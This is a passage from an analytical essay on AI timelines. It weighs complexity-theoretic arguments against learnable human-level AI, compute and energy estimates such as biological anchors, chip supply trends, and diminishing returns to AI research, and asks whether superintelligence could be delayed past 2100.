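The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a size limit *k* and some examples, each made up of a string *x* and a single bit *y*. The input is guaranteed to fit one of two cases. Either some efficient program of size *k* or less predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that this is NP-hard, even though the two cases are so far apart.

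Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves her problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call each *x* a "situation" and each *y* a "behaviour", and set *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run her method on the examples many times. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If a perfect program exists, her method will probably have found one that clearly beats chance. If none exists, nothing it found can do so. The test therefore shows which case is true.
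5. So her method would give a fast randomised solution to an NP-hard problem. If no such solution exists, neither does her method.

The last step assumes that some problems in NP have no fast randomised solution, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved either, but this assumption is the safest part of the argument. Most computer scientists still expect P ≠ NP, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, a Polish news report from late November 2026. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for algebraic formulas. These proofs don't settle the original question, but according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

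It is less clear that the computation required would be "astronomical", the word van Rooij and colleagues use. If the assumption is true, the time needed to solve an NP-hard problem grows faster than any fixed power of *n*, but it could still grow much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Twyman's *Another AI Breakthrough* describes an algorithm, found by AI, that solves the NP-hard problem 3-SAT far faster than researchers had thought possible, though the work required still grows enormously.

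### A very small program

In the cases that Hirahara proved hard, the difficulty comes from the limit on program size. The link between *x* and *y* is simple, since *y* records whether the number of ones at a secret list of positions in the string is odd or even. Hirahara points out that it is easy to find a list that fits the examples, using essentially the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether the list could be encoded in a much shorter program.

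Writing out the list takes about *n* bits, one for each position. If *K* were slightly larger than *n*, Dr Ingenia could solve all these cases quickly. They are hard only because her whole program has to be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real AI systems do not have this restriction. The numbers that make up a large language model take up many thousands of times as much memory as the longest text it can read at once.

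This doesn't refute the theorem, because *K* is part of the problem as van Rooij and colleagues define it. It also doesn't show that learning is easy for anyone with enough memory. Hirahara notes that if certain kinds of encryption are secure, there are rules that no program of practical size can learn. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore prove a similar theorem without the tight limit by making a stronger assumption. But that theorem would still have to be about human behaviour, which isn't much like the behaviour of encryption programs.

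### Guerzhoy's objection

In the main published criticism, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter *D* for two different things. When they introduce Dr Ingenia, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer could sample from efficiently. They prove that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficient rules are too hard to learn, but it doesn't follow that human behaviour is too.

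Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, shows the flaw in the proof by changing its subject. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of pictures. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs in practical time, but a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

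Human behaviour is full of patterns that a learner can use. People nearly always make legal moves at chess and mostly speak in grammatical sentences. Neighbouring points in the scenes they see also tend to have similar colours. Learning methods differ in which patterns they find easily, and researchers call these tendencies inductive biases. The network that succeeded on ImageNet suited images because it was designed to detect the same small features everywhere in a picture. A good bias can help enormously with a particular distribution, though no bias helps with every possible one.

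Van Rooij and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and a very low standard of success. Guerzhoy replies that requiring her method to work on any distribution also made her task harder. Real engineers need a method that works on only one particular distribution, so their task could be easier than hers even though their data are imperfect and their standard of success is higher.

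Guerzhoy thinks a proof that human-level AI isn't learnable would need a precise mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to account for inductive biases. He doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable. His critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij and her colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

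Their paper does suggest one. They stress that human intelligence is general. A person can play chess, work out why an opponent has left the room in anger, and later put the scene in a novel. If people can follow any procedure, their behaviour may include patterns as hard to learn as any a computer could produce. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people can hold very little in their heads and need pen and paper for long procedures. If the training data include the written steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave out something essential, the task may be impossible but uninteresting. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that a spy encrypts with a secret random key, but this failure would not show that the machine lacked intelligence.

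More recently, van Rooij and Guest have made a different criticism on Radboud University's website, comparing AI models to the tide tables that people used long before anyone understood tides. A table can predict high water without explaining it, and they think AI models don't explain thought either. They may well be right, but this is an argument about how to do psychology. It would still apply if the models predicted human behaviour perfectly, so it gives no reason to expect human-level AI to be delayed.

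### Hard in the worst case, easy in most cases

A problem is NP-hard because of its worst cases. Sudoku is NP-hard if the grid can be any size, but a phone can solve a newspaper puzzle instantly. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but a computer can always solve it quickly if each condition in the formula involves at most two variables. Anyone who claims that a particular formula is intractable therefore has to examine that formula.

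Showing that a problem's worst cases are hard does not by itself show that its typical cases are. When Hirahara wrote in 2022, proving that one implies the other for NP was still an open problem. Breaking encryption is the best-known example of a problem that seems hard in typical cases too, and people design it to be hard by choosing keys at random. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a present in which we get most of the benefits once expected only if P = NP, while encryption remains unbroken. AI now does well on many problems that are hard in theory, without a general method for solving them.

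Pebblebed (2025), an investment firm's blog, argues instead that intractability limits a machine however intelligent it is. This is true, and it's a good reason not to expect a superintelligence to break every code or find the perfect timetable for every airline. But the same limits apply to people, so a machine could far outdo every human scientist without overcoming them.

The theorem also concerns what happens as *n* grows without limit, which makes it very hard to test. Suppose a language has 50,000 words, of which 100 could naturally come next in a sentence. Picking a word at random succeeds 0.2% of the time, while a language model succeeds nearly always. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless say that existing AI fails even their low standard, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This is hard to believe for ordinary text. They could answer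 that performance will collapse in longer and more complicated situations, but the theorem doesn't specify the length at which this should happen. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a blog post, goes further, arguing that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI because its results mostly concern fully general solutions. That claim is too strong, given how well encryption works, but it seems right about this theorem.

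Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that it wouldn't help to build a mind in pieces, such as perception, language and reasoning. If engineers could learn and combine the pieces quickly, they would have a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out. This reasoning is valid, but only if the theorem applies to human behaviour.

### Why the theorem gives no date

Even a corrected theorem might have little bearing on superintelligence, because it requires Dr Ingenia's program to do what a person would do. By that standard, a chess program gets no credit for finding a winning move that no human would consider. A superintelligence would have to be capable, which often means behaving quite unlike people. Developers already train models on mathematics and code by rewarding correct answers, which is a different task from copying human behaviour. It is probably possible to prove that no fast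 method learns to act well in every possible world, but that would not rule out a superintelligence, which would only need to act well in ours.

Van Rooij and colleagues direct much of their argument at companies that call human-level AI inevitable. They argue that one can't say a search is bound to succeed without a fast procedure that provably finds the thing. That may be a fair answer to someone who claims certainty, but a forecaster who gives human-level AI a 90% chance by 2050 doesn't claim it. People often find things without a procedure that guarantees success, as Alexander Fleming did with penicillin.

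The theorem also gives no basis for distinguishing between 2030 and 2100. Suppose it did apply to human behaviour, and that each extra bit in a situation doubled the cost of learning. If developers' computing power doubled every year, they could handle one more bit each year. By the end of 2100 they would have gained 74 bits, or about nine letters of text. Learning from examples would then be hopeless now, in 2100 and in 2500. If the theorem doesn't apply to human behaviour, it gives no reason to expect a delay of even five years. The paper's phrase "next few decades" states the conclusion cautiously, but that timescale doesn't come from the mathematics.

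### Evolution and children

Anyone claiming a proof that nothing can produce human-level intelligence in practical time would have to explain how people came to exist. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) notes that physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, he argues, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept that unlikely event. It is easier to conclude that producing such creatures was never intractable.

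The Ingenia theorem doesn't cover evolution, which produced human minds without examples of human behaviour to learn from and without humans as a target. But van Rooij and colleagues also make the broader claim that there is no way to automate the creation of minds, and evolution is evidence against that. The evidence isn't conclusive because, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out, human intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck.

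Children are a better test, because billions of them have learned human behaviour and luck can't explain that. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought is computation, so a child's learning must also be computation, and it produces human behaviour after about twenty years of examples. If that behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst distributions in the theorem, children couldn't learn it either, unless they were born knowing most of it.

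Evolution has given children brains that suit the world and the people in it, or, in Guerzhoy's terms, excellent inductive biases. He accepts that people may never find biases good enough for a machine, but nobody has proved that they can't. Language models probably start with much weaker biases than children do. They make up for some of the difference by training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so how capable they can become depends partly on how much data and computing power developers can afford.

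## Could computing power or energy run short?

Developers might already have the right methods but lack enough computing power to make them work. This barrier is easier to measure than a missing idea, because researchers can estimate how much calculation a mind requires and how fast the supply of computing power is growing. They measure calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or multiplication, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

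The largest training runs of 2026 took about 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra took nearly that much, fifty million times as much as OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, according to New York Times figures cited in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Estimates of what human-level AI would need range from less than 10²⁷ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Computing power is no barrier if the lowest estimates are right, but it might remain one past 2100 if the highest are.

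### What a brain does on 12 watts

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain can, given the right software. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He relied most on a count of the signals that cross the connections between neurons, which he put at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 floating-point operations (FLOP) to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must run at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also scaled up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, but he trusted those figures less.

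Physics sets a rough upper limit on how much computation the brain can do. According to Landauer's principle, which Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020) discusses in connection with the brain, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 12 watts can therefore erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith found this reasoning fairly persuasive, though not airtight.

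Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. A single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, runs at about 10¹⁵. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, the data centre could run 700,000 human-level minds at once. If the brain needs 10¹⁷, it could run 7,000, and if the brain needs 10²¹, it could not quite run one.

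So a lack of the computing speed needed to *run* a human-level mind is very unlikely to delay anyone until 2100. Carlsmith warned that a computer would also need enough memory, and fast enough access to it. He pointed out that training a system takes far more calculation than using it. In one of his examples, training an image-recognition network took a billion times as much calculation as the network needs to classify one picture.

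### Copying a brain instead

Whole brain emulation would avoid training by copying a mind that already works. The difficulty is knowing how much detail to copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from broad functions down to quantum physics. For several levels, they estimated the computing speed required and the year in which a million dollars would buy a fast enough machine.

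| What the emulation includes | FLOP/s | Affordable by |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, their connections and their firing | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Also the electrical state of each cell's membrane | 10²² | 2033 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Every individual molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

Most participants in the workshop behind the report thought the right level was somewhere in the first three rows. The report's dates were too early. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a million dollars buys roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a fiftieth of what the first row requires, and that row was due in 2019. The shortfall hardly matters for that row, since a government that wanted a human emulation would pay $50 million for the computer.

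Getting the data is much harder. Researchers published a map of the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986, and one of the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fruit fly in 2024. If the size of the largest complete map keeps growing at the same average rate, researchers will map the 86 billion neurons of a human brain in about 2107. Two data points are too few for a reliable trend, and AI that traces neurons through microscope images may speed up the work a lot. But a map shows only which neurons connect, not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers have had the worm's map for decades and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

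Simulations of mammal brains have also been slow. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) describes how the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated mouse brain tissue in great biological detail. A supercomputer took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons, about a tenth of a mouse brain.

In 1950 Alan Turing gave a reason to doubt that researchers could work out the brain's program from people's behaviour, without mapping the brain. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier ones. He thought even a thousand years of watching might not be enough. Turing was replying to people who said human behaviour follows no laws, and he argued that our failure to find such laws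 doesn't show there are none. Later writers turned the remark into an argument, known as Turing's Wager, that nobody will produce a detailed mathematical model of the brain in any reasonable time.

The remark is a good objection to trying to recover a brain's exact workings from behaviour alone. But neuroscientists can also examine the brain directly, much as a programmer could have read the Manchester computer's memory. Turing's program also behaved like a cipher, while most human behaviour is far more regular. Even so, emulation could easily take until after 2100, though this matters only if machine learning stalls.

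### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Carlsmith at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used his estimates to forecast when developers could afford to *train* a human-level system. Nobody knew how much computation this would take, so she compared it with several natural processes that had produced or resembled human intelligence. She called these comparisons biological anchors.

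The smallest estimate is based on the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years or so. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers passed that figure in about 2022 with systems that nobody considered human-level, so today's learning methods must be much less efficient than a human's.

Several of the middle anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain, trained by current methods. The computing power needed for training then depends mostly on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. An attempt at finishing a sentence takes seconds, while an attempt at running a company might take a year. A year is about 30 million seconds, so the assumed length of an attempt can change the estimate by a factor of more than ten million.

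The largest anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have done since they first evolved. Tiny worms called nematodes dominate the total because there are so many of them. If 10²¹ worms each do 10⁴ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is roughly Cotra's figure. (Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, gives Cotra's figure as 10⁴⁵.) The idea is that engineers could, at worst, repeat evolution's search. They might need more than this, because the figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and because evolution on Earth may have been lucky.

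### Fourteen factors of ten

The evolution anchor best supports a long delay, since the others are much easier to reach. Going from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ FLOP requires fourteen factors of ten. If the largest training run grows fourfold each year, the increase takes about 23 years (14 ÷ log₁₀ 4), until around 2050. If it doubles only every three years, the increase takes about 140 years, until around 2166. To reach 10⁴¹ FLOP at the end of 2100, training runs would have to grow by about 55% each year (a factor of 10^(14/74)).

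Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At first sight, then, growth would have to slow enormously to delay human-level AI past 2100 even on the most demanding anchor. (Starting from 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead would raise the break-even rate to about 75%.)

Better algorithms shorten the wait further, because they let developers get the same result from less calculation. Forecasters combine the two trends into "effective compute", the amount of calculation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. If training runs grow fourfold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. The table gives the number of years from the end of 2026 needed to reach the evolution anchor. A figure above 74 means the anchor is reached after 2100.

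| Yearly growth of the largest training run | Algorithms stay the same | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 23 | 20 | 13 |
| 2.5-fold | 35 | 27 | 16 |
| 55% | 74 | 46 | 21 |
| 30% | 123 | 61 | 24 |
| None | never | 123 | 29 |

If algorithms improve by 30% a year, training runs need to grow by only about 19% a year to reach the evolution anchor by 2100. Algorithms can't improve threefold a year forever, but they may still be able to improve a great deal. A child learns with about 10²⁴ FLOP, 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor, though only because evolution has already supplied much of the brain's ability to learn. Whether researchers can keep finding improvements at a steady pace depends on the returns to research, which is a separate question.

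### What biological anchors got wrong

Cotra's central forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten, that looked about twenty years too late by 2026, but she got most of the hard parts right. She had expected AI to improve mainly because companies would build enormous data centres, and they did. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were also fairly close.

Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was about 3.0. Mostly for this reason, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected, a difference of almost 700-fold over six years.

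Cotra had based the estimate mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the computation needed to match the network AlexNet by a factor of 44, halving it about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because image recognition was a narrow task with a clear score that many people could work on directly. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made most of the obvious gains. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other part of her model.

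In 2025 John Crox checked a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Using measured growth rates, he got a date of 2030 for human-level AI. The choice of anchor made surprisingly little difference to the forecast. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network that plans over hours to days, would have left the forecast almost unchanged.

This record counts against a long delay, but perhaps less than it seems to. A single wrong growth rate moved the date by two decades, and a growth rate can turn out too high as well as too low. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained early on that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two numbers, above all on a continued fall in the price of computing. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model overconfident because it used fixed values for quantities that were uncertain and would change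 over time. Both criticisms apply equally to a model that gives 2030. Its growth rates come from about five exceptional years, and the supply of chips may not keep up with them.

### When AI has taken most of the chips

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly, though less quickly than before. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the signs are not statistically significant and may just reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

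The chips' capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, by 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch AI's findings, explains why this pace probably won't last. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's GB300 can do eight times as much of this work as the older H200, but the next chip, the VR200, can do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300.

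The leading AI companies have been growing faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the total. If they started at 20% and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have about 80% within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

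The chip industry has a similar limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has been giving AI a growing share of its newest production lines. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports an estimate of just under 60% for 2026 and 86% for 2027. Raising that share from 60% to 86% allows 43% more AI chips without a new factory, but raising it from 86% to 100% allows only another 16%. The parts that go around the processor were scarce even earlier. Epoch AI found that in 2025 four companies used over 90% of the world's advanced chip packaging and high-speed memory, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output.

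New factories take years to build. Epoch AI notes in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a company can rent a few chips immediately, but a very large data centre takes two to three years to build. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that by 2030 the main limit will be the supply of machines that print the finest circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. He doesn't expect electricity in the United States to be a problem. Training runs have also grown partly because they last longer, and Epoch AI thinks longer runs could stop contributing to this growth after 2027.

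Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends in computing, investment and energy can probably continue until 2030. If they do, the leading AI supercomputer would then need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Even raising that share to 10% would add only one of the fourteen factors of ten.

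Spending will therefore probably have to level off at some point, unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Growth in computing power would then come almost entirely from cheaper chips. Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* puts the more recent rate at about 49%. Both rates are below the 55% needed to reach the evolution anchor by 2100. With flat spending and no improvement in algorithms, a 30% annual rate would allow a training run of about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP at the end of 2100, and a 49% rate would allow almost 10⁴⁰.

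This is the strongest case for a delay caused by a lack of computing power, but it requires that human-level AI need nearly as much computation as all of evolution, that spending level off soon, and that researchers stop finding better algorithms. If algorithms improved by even the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, developers would reach the evolution anchor around 2088. If human-level AI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, which is what a brain would perform in 32 years at the highest speed Carlsmith took seriously, developers would reach that amount by about 2053 even with flat spending and unchanged algorithms.

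### A superintelligence that uses 2% of the Sun

Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, of the NeuroLinx Research Institute in California, think that energy is a much firmer barrier. They estimate the power that a superintelligence would need by multiplying four numbers:

*E* = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*(brain) is the 12 watts a human brain uses. The factor *f* is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain does for the same thinking, which the paper puts at 27 trillion. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, which is 8 billion. *s* is how far the machine must surpass them, and the paper sets it at 3 because a human brain is about three times as big as a chimpanzee's.

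The calculated power requirement is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Even if the machine has to surpass only one person, it needs almost 10¹⁵ watts, about 800 times the capacity of all US power stations.

The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which comes from the Blue Brain simulation. The supercomputer used 270 kilowatts to simulate 10 million neurons. Scaling up to a human brain's 100 billion neurons gives 2.7 gigawatts. Stiefel and Coggan say this is 900 million times what a brain uses, but 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only about 225 million. They then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than real tissue. Correcting the division makes their final answers four times smaller, which hardly matters because the power required is still a fraction of a star's power output.

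The obvious objection is that a machine can be intelligent without simulating a brain molecule by molecule. Stiefel and Coggan agree that it needn't copy the biology, but argue that it must still do the same amount of computation. They allow that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. This concession weakens their argument more than they seem to notice. Dividing their figure for surpassing one person by a thousand gives slightly less than American generating capacity. Correcting the division error in their figure reduces this to about a fifth of that capacity, which would make the machine absurdly expensive but not impossible.

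Landauer's principle also counts against their reply. Scaled up to a human brain, the simulation would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP per second of thought. But a 12-watt brain can erase at most 4 × 10²¹ bits per second, a hundred times fewer. Unless the supercomputer sat idle about 99% of the time, or brains compute without erasing information, a brain doesn't do most of the work the simulation does.

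Carlsmith's estimate gives a very different value of *f*. New Carlisle uses about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or about 1,600 watts per H100. If one H100 matches the speed of a brain, computers need about 130 times as much energy as brains, not 27 trillion times. Surpassing one person by Stiefel and Coggan's factor of three would then take about 5 kilowatts, roughly the power of two electric kettles.

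Surpassing all 8 billion people by the same factor would still take around ten times the world's present electricity supply. But a superintelligence probably wouldn't have to do this, because most of those people aren't trying to invent anything and about a third of them are asleep at any moment. Surpassing the world's ten million or so researchers would take about 47 gigawatts, and AI computing already uses tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, these power requirements are a hundred times larger, and surpassing the researchers would take more electricity than the world now generates. But Heffernan reports that AI supercomputers become about 34% more energy-efficient each year, and at that rate efficiency would improve a hundredfold in about 16 years.

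Stiefel and Coggan argue that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with current kinds of chip, but they don't claim it is impossible in principle. They say that hardware modelled more closely on biology might solve the problem. Even if they are right about today's chips, their argument gives no reason to think people will still be using them in 2100.

Energy is a much more serious limit on the evolution anchor. At New Carlisle's efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much electricity as the world now generates in 1.4 billion years. Better chips would help, but Landauer's principle limits how much. If each operation has to erase 100 bits, which is probably too few for an ordinary chip, a perfect computer at room temperature would still need about 260 years' worth of the world's electricity. So buying four times as much computing every year won't be enough to reach 10⁴¹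 FLOP around 2050. Getting there with hardware alone would take a vast expansion of energy supply, or computers that avoid erasing information, which are possible in theory but have never been built at anything like this scale. Better algorithms could also cut the 260 years' worth of electricity to one. That would take 21 years at Cotra's cautious rate of 30% a year, or about five at the recent rate of threefold a year.

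## Will each improvement in AI be harder than the last?

Better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips or energy, but only if researchers keep finding them. If there are diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement makes the next one harder to find, people could build human-level AI fairly soon and then wait a century or more for superintelligence, even if no key idea was missing and nobody objected to it. Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious of his structural obstacles.

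### How quickly the gains shrink

Good's intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to improve on the last by at least the same proportion. Chalmers gave an example in which the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Intelligence then levels off at about 1.21 times its starting level, whereas steady gains of 10% would take it past 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.

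Between these two cases, small differences matter a great deal. In the table, the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a fixed share of the one before.

| Each gain as a share of the one before | Level never exceeded | Generations to reach a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.21 times the start | never |
| 90% | 2.7 times | never |
| 97% | 26 times | never |
| 98% | about 130 times | 144 |
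| 99% | about 17,000 times | 65 |
| 100% | no limit | 49 |

So returns can diminish without preventing superintelligence. In this example, they prevent it only if each gain is at least 2% or 3% smaller than the one before, and nobody can predict AI research that precisely. In the 98% row, superintelligence takes 144 years at one generation a year, but only 12 years at one a month.

### Thorstad's doubts about an explosion

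In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He gives five reasons for denying that their intelligence would then grow faster and faster until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

He begins by arguing that this is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, but in one of Bostrom's models it grows that much within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Rapid growth often levels off long before that. A well-known model from 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but near the end of that year it is about eight billion.

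This is a good reason to distrust Bostrom's figure of 18 months, but a much weaker reason to expect a delay past 2100. Machine intelligence would have to increase by just under 10% a year to grow a thousandfold by the end of the century. Even if Thorstad is right that there will be no explosion, superintelligence could still arrive in the 2090s.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, and borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers make nine tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Whichever part of AI research is hardest to speed up could limit overall progress in the same way. Physical resources, such as factories and power stations, could also be bottlenecks.

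Another of Thorstad's reasons is that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. In areas such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly steady improvement. How bad this is depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. But Thorstad is surely right that a machine with a thousand times the computing power isn't a thousand times as intelligent in any ordinary sense.

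He thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes these doubts. Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person covers only a narrow range of intelligence, but an explosion needs gains to stay proportional for dozens of steps beyond that range.

Bostrom calculates the speed of improvement by dividing "optimisation power", the skilled effort spent on improving a system, by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays the same, and faster than exponential if it falls. Bostrom suggests that recalcitrance might be low because a machine could read the whole internet, move to much more hardware, or benefit from a single missing insight. Each of these could produce one big jump, but an explosion needs recalcitrance to stay low throughout.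 Thorstad's remaining reason, that good ideas become harder to find, suggests that it will rise.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one.

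The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of an industry, or of the whole economy, by the amount of research behind it. In the American economy, it has halved about every 13 years, so research effort has had to double just as often to keep growth steady. At that rate, steady growth until the end of 2100 would require about 52 times as much research as now.

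Computer chips are Thorstad's main example because they are so closely related to AI. Research productivity in the industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept doubling in capacity every two years only because companies put far more people and money into improving them.

These figures also show how productive chip research remained, so they are weaker evidence for a fizzle than they appear. In those 43 years, capacity doubled about 21 times, while research increased eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore produced about five doublings of capacity. If chips had been able to do the research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find. In the American economy as a whole, each doubling of research produced only about a third of a doubling in productivity,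 so the same feedback would have faded. Whether progress in AI will fade depends on whether AI research is more like chip research or research in the wider economy.

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect especially low returns, which they called the "complexity brake". They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more they need specialised knowledge and elaborate theories to learn anything further. Allen and Greaves thought this would slow the study of the human mind so much that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

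Few sceptics have made such an explicit prediction about 2100. This one relied on the assumption that human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought, which machine learning has largely done without. Developers don't understand their own neural networks very well either, but this hasn't stopped them from making better ones.

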